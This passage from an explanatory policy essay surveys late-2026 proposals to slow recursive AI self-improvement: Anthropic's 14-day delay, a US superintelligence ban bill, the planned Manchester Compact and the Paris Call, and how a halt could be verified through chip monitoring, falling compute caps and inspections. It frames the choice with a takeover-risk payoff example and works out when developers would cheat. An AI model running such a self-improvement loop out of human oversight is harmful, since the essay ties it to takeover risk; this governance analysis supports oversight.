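Anthropic also decided in November to wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which directly affects the self-improvement loop. If every developer did this for every new model, each generation would take at least two weeks, which would rule out singular growth. Up to 26 generations a year would still be possible, so the delay would be a very weak limit by itself.

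### What governments have proposed

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go furthest. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. Sanders called again for a pause and a ban in a speech in early December, in which he described AI as a national emergency.

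Even if the bill became law, it would not bind developers in China. But it could still have a large effect. Most of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, so Vinge's "someone else" would have to catch up with much less hardware.

Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress. Its effect would depend on how the law defined the term. If it covered any AI that helps improve AI, it would prohibit much of what leading companies do every day. If it covered only development with no people involved, a company could comply by having somebody approve each step without understanding it.

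Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on November 30, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could reach the countries that matter most. But it is still only a plan, and the G20 can't force its members to keep their agreements. In December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British law.

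Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, have signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, The Next Web, November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

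Neither the Paris Call nor the plan for the Manchester Compact would require any company to stop training a model. They could still help, because companies that share alerts and allow outside testing learn more about what their rivals are doing. A developer that would wait if the others did needs that information. But as of December 2026, none of these three measures stops a company from running the loop as fast as it can.

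### What a halt would have to control

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments prepare tools to verify agreements on the pace of AI progress, watch data centers that run automated AI research, and develop ways to pause particular kinds of work there. Chips are easier to monitor than algorithms because they are physical objects that relatively few factories can make, whereas an employee can memorize an algorithm and take it to another company.

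Stopping the supply of new chips would not be enough to prevent a software intelligence explosion, which uses existing hardware. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. That is difficult because the same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and run AI research in the afternoon. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model, its researchers moved most of the computing power to other models, so a rule about one model or one kind of training run could easily fail.

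A halt could limit the computing power anyone may use to train a single model, but the limit would have to keep falling. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a developer can train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power after one year and a twenty-seventh after three. The limit could fall more slowly if the halt also reduced research on algorithms, though inspectors would find that research harder to detect than a large data center.

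Imperfect verification can still discourage cheating. In the example with a 20% risk of takeover, racing alone is worth 80 and waiting together is worth 50. If a cheater caught by inspectors gets nothing, waiting is better than cheating once the chance of being caught is above 37.5% (80 × 0.625 = 50). Even a developer that sees no danger would be better off waiting if that chance was above 50%.

Inspectors also have to catch the cheater in time. If a secret training run takes three months and a monthly inspection has a 15% chance of finding it, three inspections together have about a 39% chance, which is just enough to deter cheating in the 20% case. If better algorithms shorten the run to one month, there is only one inspection, and cheating is worth the risk again unless inspections become more frequent or much more thorough.

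A treaty without inspections may not restrain the countries that sign it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which does not provide for inspections, and then secretly ran a huge program to develop such weapons. To allow inspections under an AI treaty, governments would have to let foreigners learn about data centers that also do military and commercial work, and they might well refuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could also abuse its power by slowing every AI company except one it favors.

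A halt also couldn't undo what developers have already released. Anyone with enough chips can keep running a downloaded open-weight model and use it for AI research. If algorithms keep improving, the work that only a few companies can do now will require a smaller data center each year, so inspectors will have more and more places to watch.
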